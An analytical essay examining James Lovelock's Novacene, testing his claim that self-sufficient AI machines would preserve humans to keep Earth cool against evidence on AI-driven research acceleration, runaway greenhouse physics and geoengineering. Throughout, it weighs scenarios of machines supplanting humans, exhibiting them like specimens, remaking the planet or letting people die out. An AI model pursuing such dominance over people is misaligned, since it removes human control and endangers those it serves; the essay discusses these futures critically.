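Lovelock described several ways people might live alongside such beings. In the extract published by Nautilus, machine scientists exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. He also suggested that people would delight the machines as flowers and pets delight us. He found negotiation between the two sides almost impossible to imagine, and advised humans to think of themselves as dogs, which do not expect to be in charge of their owners. At other times he called humans collaborators, who would keep living in their own societies and lose only their position as the most intelligent creatures on Earth.

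These are very different futures. A collaborator has some say in what happens, while a pet depends on its owner's affection, and a botanical garden needs only a few specimens of each species. Lovelock's argument about the climate supports only collaboration, because it depends on humans being useful. But when BBC Science Focus asked him what humans would contribute, he said their function was "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", even though he expected the machines to be far more intelligent.

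Lovelock was vague about what the machines would look like, suggesting spheres, something light and perhaps transparent, or no physical form at all. He was more definite about their place in nature. They would be a new kingdom of life. According to Springer Nature Communities' *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, he thought they would form a second biosphere alongside the present one.

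He did not expect this coexistence to last forever. Powell describes a later stage in which the machines, which don't need oxygen, remake the Earth for themselves. Solar panels might replace green plants, and trees might bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen would become scarce, the sky would turn from blue to brown, and the organic part of Gaia would probably die.

Alternatively, the machines might leave for Mars. Lovelock imagined them deciding that the Earth had too much water, and oxygen that corrodes metal. Elsewhere he insisted that nowhere in the solar system was better than the Earth, and he ridiculed plans for human colonies on Mars. But Mars is a terrible home for people largely because it has so little air and liquid water, and a machine might see both shortages as advantages.

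Lovelock thought that electronic life could not arise without an intelligent organic species to make it, because nature does not produce components such as ultrafine wires of pure metal. He then argued that humans must be the first such species in the universe, because the machines of an earlier one would by now "be everywhere" and astronomers would have noticed them. This assumes that intelligent machines spread from star to star. Here too he was inconsistent, because he expected our own machines to stay on Earth at first. If such machines tend to stay on their home planet, the universe could contain many of them without our knowing.

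### The eight premises

Lovelock never set out his case as a formal argument, and he scattered the parts of it through the book. Put in order, they are these:

1. Machines will become self-sufficient and design their own successors.
2. They will stay on Earth, where average temperatures near 50°C would destroy them too.
3. Without active cooling the Earth will head there.
4. Organic life is the best available means of cooling.
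5. The machines will see this and act on it.
6. Keeping organic life includes keeping humans.
7. What is kept going is still Gaia.
8. Its survival and the growth of understanding matter more than human primacy, so the handover is welcome.

The first five premises support the forecast that machines will preserve organic life for their own sake. Lovelock used "active cooling" to mean mainly that plants and algae remove carbon dioxide from the air. He thought self-interest would leave the machines "obliged to join us in the project to keep the planet cool", without any "imposed rules".

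Premise 6 extends the forecast to people, and Lovelock did little to defend it. He usually moved from organic life to "our species" within a sentence or two, as though one implied the other. Penguin Random House's *Novacene*, the publisher's summary, does the same. It argues that the machines need Gaia's cooling system and Gaia depends on organic life, so "we will be partners", although algae have a better claim than people to be partners in cooling.

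Premises 7 and 8 are about whether the predicted future would be good. Someone could accept that machines will keep the planet alive but deny that a planet run by machines is Gaia in any sense worth caring about, or that people should be glad to hand it over. Lovelock wrote that the need to keep Gaia alive would determine the future, "not the selfish needs of humans or other intelligent species". He applied this to machines as well as humans.

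The argument can therefore fail in part. If keeping organic life does not require keeping humans, the machines might tend the forests and let people die out. Lovelock would then have been right about the climate but wrong that humans and machines would live in peace. Even if all his predictions are correct, he could be wrong to welcome that future if human primacy matters more than he thought.

The premises must also hold at the same time. The machines must be able to look after themselves but not yet able to cool the planet without living things. Lovelock expected them to be good at geoengineering, and suggested that they might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors. If the mirrors cooled the planet well enough, premise 4 would be false. That is probably why he often added "initially" or "for a while at least" when he wrote about cooperation. His argument supports a peaceful first stage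 of unknown length, and he admitted that nobody could guess what would follow it.

### Do machines design their successors?

Premise 1 claims both that artificial intelligence will design better artificial intelligence, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that machines will be able to keep themselves going without people. Lovelock expected both, but they require different abilities, and the first is much closer to being true.

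The most detailed evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data and interviewing employees at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

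The estimate is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and the same method gave 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. Even so, a doubling caused largely by AI is the kind of feedback that Lovelock predicted, and it came seven years after his book.

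Other companies report heavy use of AI in their research. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day of work its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including about 91 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind.

But writing the code is only part of the work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company counted a change as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction, so some of the remaining 12 per cent also involved people.

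On 29 November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more like Lovelock. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, meaning that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important at every stage even if people's decisions or a shortage of chips still limited the overall pace. The October finding remains the better guide to how independent the machines are, because it is based on a count of who did the work.

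METR's second report of the month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows where people are still needed. The researchers measured the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that different assumptions about the human times changed the doubling rate by less than 10 per cent, though the lengths could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

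The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Choosing a promising direction for research is harder to learn from such checks, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

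Nobody knows whether the process will keep speeding up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI does more research, which in turn produces better AI. He argues that the doubling at Anthropic disproves the view that a shortage of computing power would stop the loop almost at once. The shortage could still stop it later, because researchers need chips to run experiments, and an AI cannot avoid the wait for them by reasoning better. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he thinks a runaway intelligence explosion is far from inevitable.

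Cotra (2026) proposes a demanding test of full automation in *Six milestones for AI automation*. AI would pass if the leading AI company dismissed its entire technical staff and its progress slowed by less than a quarter. The machines would then be designing their successors in Lovelock's sense. AI could not pass this test at Google DeepMind today, where people still contribute to most changes. But the writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI might do nearly all of that company's research by the end of 2027. The trend might not continue, but this part of premise 1 no longer looks far-fetched.

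### Could machines look after themselves?

Self-sufficiency is much further away. AI software runs on chips, in buildings that people maintain. Miners dig the quartz and copper for the chips, refineries purify both, and factories print the circuits with machines that contain many thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers. Other workers build and repair power stations, cables and cooling systems. An AI that could redesign its own software perfectly would still depend on all of this work.

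Cotra points out that removing humans from any major sector of the economy would reduce its output to zero, as has always been the case. Modern farm machinery is far better than a medieval plough, but neither works without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector by themselves, however slowly. Lovelock's scenario would require machines to reach adequacy in mining, manufacturing, transport and energy together, because a failure in any one would eventually stop the others.

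Robots are nowhere near this. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 discussion, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation was 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected superintelligence in 2027. Even if Kokotajlo is right, a superintelligence would at first need people to build its robots.

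By Lovelock's definition, cyborgs do not yet exist. They need only be as self-sufficient as humans, who themselves depend on plants and bacteria. But a human body grows from a single cell, repairs itself and makes new humans out of food. If everyone disappeared, most electricity grids would probably fail within days, and even the most intelligent software would stop running.

Machines could still become the leading intelligence on Earth before they were self-sufficient. They might make the important scientific discoveries, and perhaps the important decisions, while people went on running the mines and power stations. The machines would then need human workers, which would give them a strong reason, unrelated to Gaia, to keep people alive. Lovelock did not use this argument, which would be stronger than his own until robots could do the work. After that, the peace he predicted would have to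 depend on the climate.

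## Would overheating destroy machines too?

Lovelock's climate argument relies on two physical premises. Premise 2 is that machines will stay on Earth, where an average temperature near 50°C would destroy them as well as living things. Premise 3 is that the Earth will get that hot unless something actively cools it.

### Where the limit comes from

Lovelock knew that electronics can withstand more heat than organic life. In the extract reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100*, he put the temperature limit for electronic life at perhaps 200°C. But he thought no machine on an ocean planet would ever face that temperature, because above 50°C the environment becomes "corrosively destructive". He called it a remarkable chance that organic and electronic life had almost the same temperature limit on Earth.

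Lovelock explains his reasoning in more detail in the extract in Nautilus. A warm sea puts more water vapour into the air, the vapour traps heat, and the heat evaporates more water. He thought this feedback would soon become irreversible if the Earth's average temperature reached 47°C. The ocean would eventually become supercritical steam, which fills space like a gas but dissolves solids like a liquid. Basalt would dissolve in it and release hydrogen, the hydrogen would escape to space, and the Earth would end up like Venus.

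He chose 47°C mainly by considering what people can bear, with little regard to oceans. He had noticed the figure on weather maps in the hot summer of 2018 and thought it close to that limit. He also recalled from his wartime burns that a copper rod at 50°C damaged the skin in one minute, while a cooler one did no harm in five. These observations concern human bodies and the air in one place on one afternoon, but a planet that averages 47°C is far hotter than one with cities that sometimes reach it. In the same passage he suggested two other danger points, a sea surface above 40°C and a global average of 30°C.

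A limit of 47°C for organisms is too low. In *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, Graham, Halevy and Abbot describe a plant from Death Valley that photosynthesises fastest at that temperature. A grass from hot springs can survive weeks of daily exposure to soil at 65°C, with the help of a fungus that carries a virus. Most crops and trees would die well before that.

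### How a runaway greenhouse works

Normally a warmer planet radiates more heat, which restores the balance with the sunlight it absorbs. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain how water vapour can break this rule. (Watson is the scientist who built Daisyworld with Lovelock.)

When the air holds enough water vapour, heat from the surface can no longer escape directly to space. It escapes only from a layer high in the atmosphere, which stays at the same temperature however hot the ground becomes. Further warming only adds steam below that layer. The planet can therefore lose no more than roughly 300 watts per square metre. If it absorbs more sunlight than that, it warms until the whole ocean has evaporated and the surface is at about 1,100°C, hot enough to shine at wavelengths that steam lets through. The final temperature may be lower, because according to *Climates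 of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026), older models of such steam atmospheres overestimated the surface temperature by several hundred degrees.

The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, well below the ceiling. Carbon dioxide can make the surface much hotter, but it does not add sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson therefore think it unlikely that greenhouse gases alone could start a full runaway, even in principle. The planet would also have to become darker. If it reflected about 16 per cent of sunlight instead of 30, it would absorb about 45 more watts per square metre. Removing every low cloud would add only about 25 watts. But they warn that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

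A milder state, the moist greenhouse, requires only that the Earth be warm enough for large amounts of water vapour to reach the upper atmosphere. At present, a cold layer of air about 10 to 17 kilometres up makes the vapour condense before it can rise further. On a much hotter Earth, this layer would stop less of it. Sunlight would then split the vapour in the upper atmosphere, and the hydrogen would escape into space. The climate can be stable in this state, but the Earth slowly loses its ocean.

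### Is 47°C a real threshold?

A runaway starts when a planet absorbs too much sunlight, so no single surface temperature can mark its beginning on every planet. Climate models still show roughly how hot the Earth would be when it happened:

- Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, found that the Earth stayed stable until sunlight was about 10 per cent stronger than now. By then its average temperature was about 62°C.
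- Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, followed the climate past that point. The runaway took hold at about 67°C, and the surface then took more than a century to warm by another 80°C or so.
- Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, used a different model, which had still not run away with 21 per cent more sunlight and an average above 87°C.

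All three figures are well above 47°C. *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, by Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), is the work closest to Lovelock's view. They simulated a planet with no land and found stable climates up to about 25°C and from about 61°C, but none in between. As the planet warmed past 25°C, its winds weakened and high clouds that trap heat spread across the tropics. Above about 57°C, the clouds grew thick enough to reflect more sunlight, and the warming stopped.

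On such a planet, a climate at 47°C would already be warming towards 61°C. The planet would also be difficult to cool again. It made the jump when carbon dioxide reached 1,520 parts per million, and it stayed hot when the researchers cut the gas to 770, a level at which a cool planet stays cool. This partly supports Lovelock's claim that the change would be irreversible, but the planet ended up with a hot ocean rather than becoming another Venus.

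Newer models give different results for the same range. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, kept carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million and made the sun brighter. The average temperature was 36°C with 14 per cent more sunlight and 75°C with 20 per cent more, so the planet must warm very quickly at some point between the two. But in *Detectability of biosignatures in warm, water-rich atmospheres* (2024), a living planet with 20 per cent more sunlight settles at 46°C, almost exactly Lovelock's limit. Its air holds about a tenth as much water vapour as the air in Wolf and Toon's hottest case.

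Another threshold may lie just below Lovelock's. *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets* (2025) treats an average temperature of 40°C as catastrophic, partly because rainfall should decrease with further warming. Rock weathering, the Earth's main thermostat, needs rain, so it might stop working.

The figure of 47°C therefore falls in a range where the climate may well be unstable, though it is not a real threshold. Crossing that range would probably leave the Earth at 60–75°C, which matters for premise 2 because machines could probably function there. Many electronic parts in cars tolerate 125°C, and supercritical steam forms only above 374°C. Cooling would be the main difficulty, making computing expensive but not impossible. A chip loses heat only to something colder than itself. At 85°C, it is 70 degrees hotter than air at 15°C but only 15 degrees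 hotter than air at 70°C, so in the hotter air it would need nearly five times as much cooling surface or airflow.

A full runaway greenhouse effect would destroy every computer that now exists, but better engineering may produce ones that could survive it. In 2016 NASA engineers ran silicon carbide circuits for three weeks in a chamber that imitated the surface of Venus, at about 460°C. The most complex circuit had about two dozen transistors, while a leading AI chip has more than 100 billion.

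### The brightening sun

The sun grows brighter because it turns hydrogen into helium, which makes its core denser and hotter and speeds up the reaction. Haqq-Misra and Wolf use a standard formula for this:

L = 1 / (1 − 0.38t / 4.55)

Here L is the sun's brightness relative to today and t is the time from now in billions of years. The sun will be 0.8 per cent brighter in 100 million years, 9 per cent brighter in a billion and 20 per cent brighter in two billion.

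The direct effect of 1 per cent more sunlight on temperature is small. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the temperature rises by only a quarter of 1 per cent. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvins (−18°C), so the rise is about 0.6°C.

Lovelock's own figure was much larger. Springer Nature Communities reports his claim that the sun gives out 20 per cent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago, enough to raise the Earth's surface to 50°C. Without feedback, a 20 per cent increase warms the planet by only about 12°C, so an Earth that began at 15°C would now be at 27°C. Feedbacks would have to almost triple that warming to reach 50°C.

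Feedbacks of that strength are plausible. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, the next 4.4 per cent increase in sunlight warms the Earth by about 8°C if carbon dioxide stays the same. That is 1.8°C for each 1 per cent, three times the direct effect, mostly because warm air holds more water vapour and melting ice exposes darker ground. So 50°C is a reasonable estimate for a planet whose carbon dioxide never changes. On a real planet, rock weathering would remove some of the gas as the climate warmed, with or without life. Premise 3 is therefore safer if it relies on the estimates of biological weathering, which put the Earth's average temperature today at perhaps 30–50°C without life.

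### How long the biosphere will last

Lovelock helped start the study of when the brightening sun will end life on Earth. In 1982 he and Whitfield calculated that plants had only about 100 million years left. They expected the danger to come from lack of food rather than heat. As the sun warms the Earth, weathering removes more carbon dioxide from the air, and most plants cannot grow once it falls below about 150 parts per million.

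Ken Caldeira and James Kasting extended the estimate to 900 million years in 1992. They pointed out that some plants, including maize and sugar cane, concentrate carbon dioxide inside their leaves and can live on as little as 10 parts per million.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) reached a longer estimate by changing how weathering works in the model. Recent evidence suggests that weathering responds less to temperature than earlier researchers assumed. Plants also speed it up by releasing carbon dioxide into the soil from their roots. When plants begin to starve, they release less, weathering slows, and carbon dioxide in the air stops falling or rises for a time. Plants can then survive until heat kills them, at an assumed limit of 65°C. The three researchers think heat is more likely to kill plants than starvation, but they cannot rule out starvation.

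Haqq-Misra and Wolf considered two extremes. In one, weathering removes just enough carbon dioxide to hold the temperature steady. In the other, carbon dioxide stays constant and the planet warms.

| Estimate | Time left for plants (billions of years) | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982 | 0.1 | Lack of carbon dioxide |
| Caldeira and Kasting, 1992 | 0.9 | Lack of carbon dioxide |
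| Graham and colleagues, overheating case | 1.6–1.86 | Heat |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, steady temperature | 1.35–1.84 | Lack of carbon dioxide |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, steady carbon dioxide | 1.68–1.87 | Heat |

The higher figures rely on generous assumptions about how little carbon dioxide or how much heat plants can tolerate. In Leconte and colleagues' model, a runaway greenhouse effect could also begin sooner, after a little more than a billion years.

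The steady-temperature case is awkward for Lovelock. In it, the Earth still averages 15°C two billion years from now, but most plants have died because the process he admired for cooling the planet has removed too much carbon dioxide. Such an Earth would suit machines that needed a cool planet but did not need plants.

### A very slow danger

Lovelock gave the Earth several hundred million more years, and he granted that this might seem "equivalent to infinity" to electronic life. The newer estimates are several times longer.

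Even with feedbacks, the brightening sun now warms the Earth by about 1.5°C in 100 million years, or less than two millionths of a degree in a century. People are now warming it more than a million times as fast.

A machine that thinks fast isn't necessarily short-sighted, and one that could repair itself indefinitely might care about the distant future. But it would have more than a billion years to prepare, so it wouldn't need to begin now. It could also wait for a better method of cooling than the one the Earth already has.

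### Asteroids and volcanoes on a warm planet

Lovelock also argued that an asteroid or a huge eruption could disable the cooling of an already warm planet, an argument that does not depend on such immense periods. He thought carbon dioxide might then build up until the average temperature reached 47°C.

A large enough asteroid could heat the Earth directly. Goldblatt and Watson note that the impact would create runaway conditions at once, though the steam would slowly condense afterwards. But boiling away the whole ocean would take an asteroid several hundred kilometres across, and the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres wide. Smaller impacts and great eruptions cool the Earth at first, because dust and sulphur block sunlight for years, so the danger Lovelock described would come only after the air had cleared.

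How fast carbon dioxide would then build up depends on its sources:

- **Dead plants and soil.** These hold about 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the air does. If all of it burned or rotted and stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would roughly triple and the Earth would warm by about 5°C.
- **Volcanoes.** By the figure that Graham's team use, volcanoes release about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At that rate the amount in the air would take some 10,000 years to double, even if the sea and the rocks absorbed none of it.

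Neither source would bring the Earth near 47°C within thousands of years. Seeds, spores and microbes would have all that time to recolonise the land and sea.

The worst case on record is the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. Lovelock used it as his example of an accident severe enough to disable Gaia. Most geologists blame immense eruptions in Siberia, which released carbon dioxide for many thousands of years. The Earth warmed by about 10°C, and most marine species died out. The oceans did not boil, and life eventually recovered.

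The sun is about 2 per cent brighter now than it was then, which adds about 5 watts of heating per square metre, a little more than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. If the same event warmed today's Earth by 10°C, the average temperature would be about 25°C, the edge of the stable range on Popp's ocean planet. If the Earth were already 5°C warmer, the average would reach 30°C, which Lovelock suggested as a possible tipping point. But in two other models that Popp and colleagues examined, the climate becomes unusually sensitive only at about 37–42°C.

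The accident argument therefore has some physical basis, but it concerns a very rare event. If a disaster of Permian size happens once in 250 million years, the chance of one beginning in any given century is about one in 2.5 million. Machines might also prevent such a disaster or limit the damage. They could deflect an asteroid, and eruptions like those in Siberia last long enough to allow a response.

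### What emissions add

Greenhouse gas emissions are the only one of these dangers already under way. Lovelock quoted the climate scientist James Hansen's warning that people could find themselves aboard the "Venus Express". Hansen had written in 2009 that burning all the world's coal, oil, gas, tar sands and tar shale would make a runaway greenhouse effect a "dead certainty".

Goldblatt and Watson wrote their paper partly in answer to Hansen. They thought he was wrong about a full runaway but could not exclude a jump to a moist greenhouse. The air now contains about 430 parts per million of carbon dioxide. An earlier calculation put the amount needed for the jump above 10,000, probably more than all conventional fossil fuels could supply. Popp's simulated planet needed only about 1,500, but it started some 6°C warmer than the Earth, so the real threshold should be higher.

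Emissions alone are thus very unlikely to make the Earth uninhabitable for machines. But they reduce the safety margin, since any later accident would strike a warmer planet. Lovelock was right about that, and it is a reason to cut emissions whether or not machines ever take over.

Machines might also heat the Earth themselves. People use about 20 trillion watts of energy, and nearly all of it ends as heat. Spread over the whole Earth, this is only 0.04 watts per square metre. If a machine economy used a hundred times as much, from nuclear power for example, it would release about 4 watts per square metre, as much as doubling carbon dioxide adds. Energy use would reach that level in about 150 years if it grew at 3 per cent a year. Lovelock expected nuclear power to supply the machines but did not discuss their waste heat. That heat would give them a far more urgent reason to care about the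 Earth's temperature than the ageing sun does.

### What computers need from the Earth

The machines could also avoid overheating by leaving the Earth, as Lovelock imagined when he called oxygen and water a nuisance to them. He argued that 50°C would be deadly because the Earth is an ocean planet, and this is also a reason for a self-sufficient machine to prefer a dry planet.

Today's computers cannot leave so easily, because they need a great deal of electricity and a way to shed the heat it produces. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. Cooling takes about 7 per cent of the electricity in efficient centres and more than 30 per cent in inefficient ones. Many centres cool themselves by evaporating water. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National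 Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres this way in 2023.

Hot weather already makes machines fail. When London reached 40°C in July 2022, cooling systems broke down at Google and Oracle data centres, and some of their services stopped. The designers of those systems had not planned for such heat, but data centres built for it operate in the deserts of Arizona and the Persian Gulf. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia said that water as warm as 45°C could cool its newest servers. Today's machines therefore need cooler places on the planet much more than they need a particular average temperature.

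The Earth has other advantages for machines. Its air and water carry heat away, and its atmosphere and magnetic field block radiation that damages chips. It also has all the existing mines and factories. Mars is colder, but its thin air removes little heat, and the planet receives less than half as much sunlight as the Earth.

### Computing in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space, where some orbits have almost constant sunlight and nobody competes for land or water. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia chip of the kind that data centres use for AI. Google announced that month that it planned to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. So far, the computing capacity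 in orbit is very small compared with that on the ground, where the largest new centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

Computers are hard to cool in space, even though it is cold, because there is no air or water to carry heat away and a satellite can lose it only by radiation. A flat panel at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts from each square metre of each side. A data centre that uses a billion watts, about the size of the largest now under construction, would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of such panels and more than 3 square kilometres of solar cells. Engineers could build this in many small pieces, but rockets would have to lift all of it. Google's researchers estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before the cost could compare with that of energy on the ground, and thought this might happen by the mid-2030s.

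A computer in orbit is not exposed to the Earth's climate, but it depends on the factories that make its chips and the rockets that carry replacements. A flood or heatwave that stopped those factories would eventually stop the computer too. Machines would be free of the Earth only when they could mine and manufacture elsewhere, which self-sufficient machines, by Lovelock's definition, might learn to do. His argument from overheating therefore applies best to the period after machines stop needing people and before they can survive without the Earth.

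## Would machines have reason to keep living things, and humans?

Lovelock thought that if machines ran their own mines and factories but still lived on the Earth and needed it to stay cool, they would look after living things, including people, out of self-interest. According to Springer Nature Communities, he wrote that the Novacene might even become "one of the most peaceful ages of the Earth".

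### The argument from self-interest

Most plans for safe artificial intelligence depend on something people put into the machines, such as good values or a habit of obedience, but Lovelock did not count on this. In the extract in *James Lovelock at 100*, he described the machines as "unencumbered by human rules" and said that people could neither guess nor dictate what they would do in the long term. He still expected them to keep the human species going, and even to be "eager" to do so.

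The argument is attractive because a physical need is harder to remove than a rule. A machine that can redesign itself could delete a rule, and a careless or hostile builder could leave it out. Even if a machine rewrites its software, its chips must still shed heat, so a cool planet remains useful to it. The same need would apply to machines built by any company or country, including machines that did not care about people.

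Talking to Powell, Lovelock compared the machines to a new kingdom of life that would relate to humans as animals do to plants. Animals are far quicker than plants but have always needed them. He thought the machines would be good gardeners of the Earth and would soon find that working with people "in a benevolent way" was much better than a war.

Animals depend on plants because they cannot make their own food from sunlight. Machines would depend on organic life in the same way only if it cooled the planet better than anything they could build. They would also have to want a cool planet and be able to work together to keep it cool. Even then, humans would be safe only if they were among the organisms that do the cooling.

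### A shade for 1 per cent of sunlight

Lovelock told Appleyard that organic life can maintain Gaia but that life made of silicon chips could not do it alone. He pointed out that on a hot day a conifer is much cooler than a nearby slate roof, because the tree evaporates water. The example shows local cooling, but the vapour releases the same heat when it condenses higher up, so the planet cools much less than the tree does.

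But the mirrors he imagined would substitute for living things. He told BBC Science Focus that the machines could easily carry out such projects, and that humans conceivably could too.

The size of a shade in space is easy to estimate. Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Deflective Sunshades*, a study from the European Space Agency, give this formula:

R = R☉ × (d / D) × √f

Here R is the radius of the shade, R☉ is the radius of the sun (696,300 kilometres), d is the distance from the Earth to the shade, D is the distance from the Earth to the sun (151 million kilometres) and f is the fraction of sunlight to block. To block 1 per cent of sunlight, the shade must cover 1 per cent of the sun's disc as seen from the Earth, so it must be larger the further it is from the Earth.

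The obvious place for the shade is about 1.5 million kilometres away, at a point between the Earth and the sun where an object can keep pace with the Earth. There it would need a radius of about 690 kilometres and an area of 1.5 million square kilometres. But sunlight would push it out of position, so engineers would have to place it closer to the sun and make it heavier than its strength requires. Its mass would be lowest at 2.36 million kilometres from the Earth, where it would need an area of 3.7 million square kilometres, somewhat more than India. Even a shade that cast its whole shadow on the Earth would need 1.3 million square kilometres, or 1 per cent of the area of the Earth's disc.

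The team calculates that a perfectly reflective shade of this kind would weigh about 165 million tonnes, and an ideal black one about 28 million. They propose instead tilting the reflecting surfaces so that the light only just misses the Earth, which reduces the light's push on the shade and therefore the mass required. They do not suggest that anyone could build it soon.

Blocking 1 per cent of sunlight would cancel about 120 million years of solar brightening. Other methods could do the same job:

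| Method | Amount needed to offset 1 per cent of sunlight | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shade in space | 1.5–3.7 million km² | Launching it and keeping it in position |
| Mirrors in sunny deserts | About 11 million km², more than the Sahara | Land, dust and repairs |
| Sulphur dioxide in the upper air | Roughly 10–20 million tonnes a year | The particles fall out within a year or two |

The figure for mirrors assumes that they reflect 90 per cent of sunlight, compared with 35 per cent for sand, and that the air absorbs or scatters back a fifth of the reflected light. The sulphur method imitates volcanoes. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the Earth by around half a degree for a year.

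A shade in space looks far too expensive for people to build. Borgue and Hein (2021), in *A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation*, put the mass of earlier designs at 10 to 100 million tonnes and their cost at about a thousand times that of cooling methods on the Earth. Their own very thin, transparent design would weigh about 620,000 tonnes and still need 100 to 1,000 launches a year for ten years.

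Machines that could copy themselves would find the shade easier to build. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, imagines robots that mine an asteroid, begin by making one tonne of material a year and double their capacity annually. At that rate they would have made enough for the 165-million-tonne shade within 28 years. Nobody has built such robots, but premise 1 is that machines will become self-sufficient and design their own successors. The better they are at this, the less they need living things to cool the planet, which counts against premise 4.

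### Replacing what life does to carbon dioxide

A shade that blocks 1 per cent of sunlight would offset only the brightening of the sun. If the machines also let organic life die, they would have to replace the cooling it now provides, which is probably a few tens of degrees. Different climate models imply that 1 per cent less sunlight cools the planet by about 1.2 to 1.8°C, so offsetting the 33°C in the earlier worked example of a lifeless Earth would mean blocking between 18 and 28 per cent. At the distance that minimises its mass, the shade would have an area of 67 to 104 million square kilometres, as much as two-thirds of the Earth's land area.

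The shade would have to keep growing, because rock would weather very slowly on a cool, lifeless planet while volcanoes went on adding carbon dioxide.

Removing the carbon dioxide would be much easier. Lovelock wrote of plants and algae pumping it down from the air. They take up enormous quantities, but decay and breathing return almost all of it. Only the small remainder matters over geological time. It balances the carbon dioxide that volcanoes emit, about 330 million tonnes a year by the figure already given. Existing machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne. Capturing 330 million tonnes would take about 660 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 2 per cent of the world's electricity and about one and a half times what data centres used in 2024.

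This is a serious problem for premise 4. The task Lovelock credited to life is immense over a hundred million years but quite small in any one year, and a civilisation of machines would probably have the resources to do it.

Machines would need far more energy to undo the effects of getting rid of living things than to replace them. Dead plants and soil could release up to 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Capturing all of it from the air would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about 470 years, although the sea would absorb a good part of it first. The end of life in the sea would add more, because plankton carry carbon into the deep ocean when they die and sink. Without them, the air might hold another 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Machines that wanted a cool planet would therefore have a strong reason not to destroy the living world quickly, even if they could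 later manage without it.

### The land and light that organisms use

Organic life also takes up room that machines could use for solar panels, but generating the 20 trillion watts that people now use would leave plenty of room for forests. Sunlight on land averages about 180 watts per square metre over day and night, and a good solar panel turns a fifth of it into electricity, so the panels would cover about 560,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of France.

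A machine economy a hundred times larger would need 56 million square kilometres, which is more than a third of all land and more than the area of all the world's forests. The machines would then have to choose between energy and trees, unless they got their energy from nuclear power or from space. Lovelock anticipated this when he imagined panels replacing green plants, though he placed it in a later stage of the Novacene.

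The science writer Tom Chivers, who reviewed *Novacene* for UnHerd, doubted that there would be an earlier stage. He argued that if the machines are as powerful as Lovelock believed, they may not need to keep the Earth in any recognisable form. He asked what would stop them from removing the warm atmosphere or turning the whole planet into memory banks and processors.

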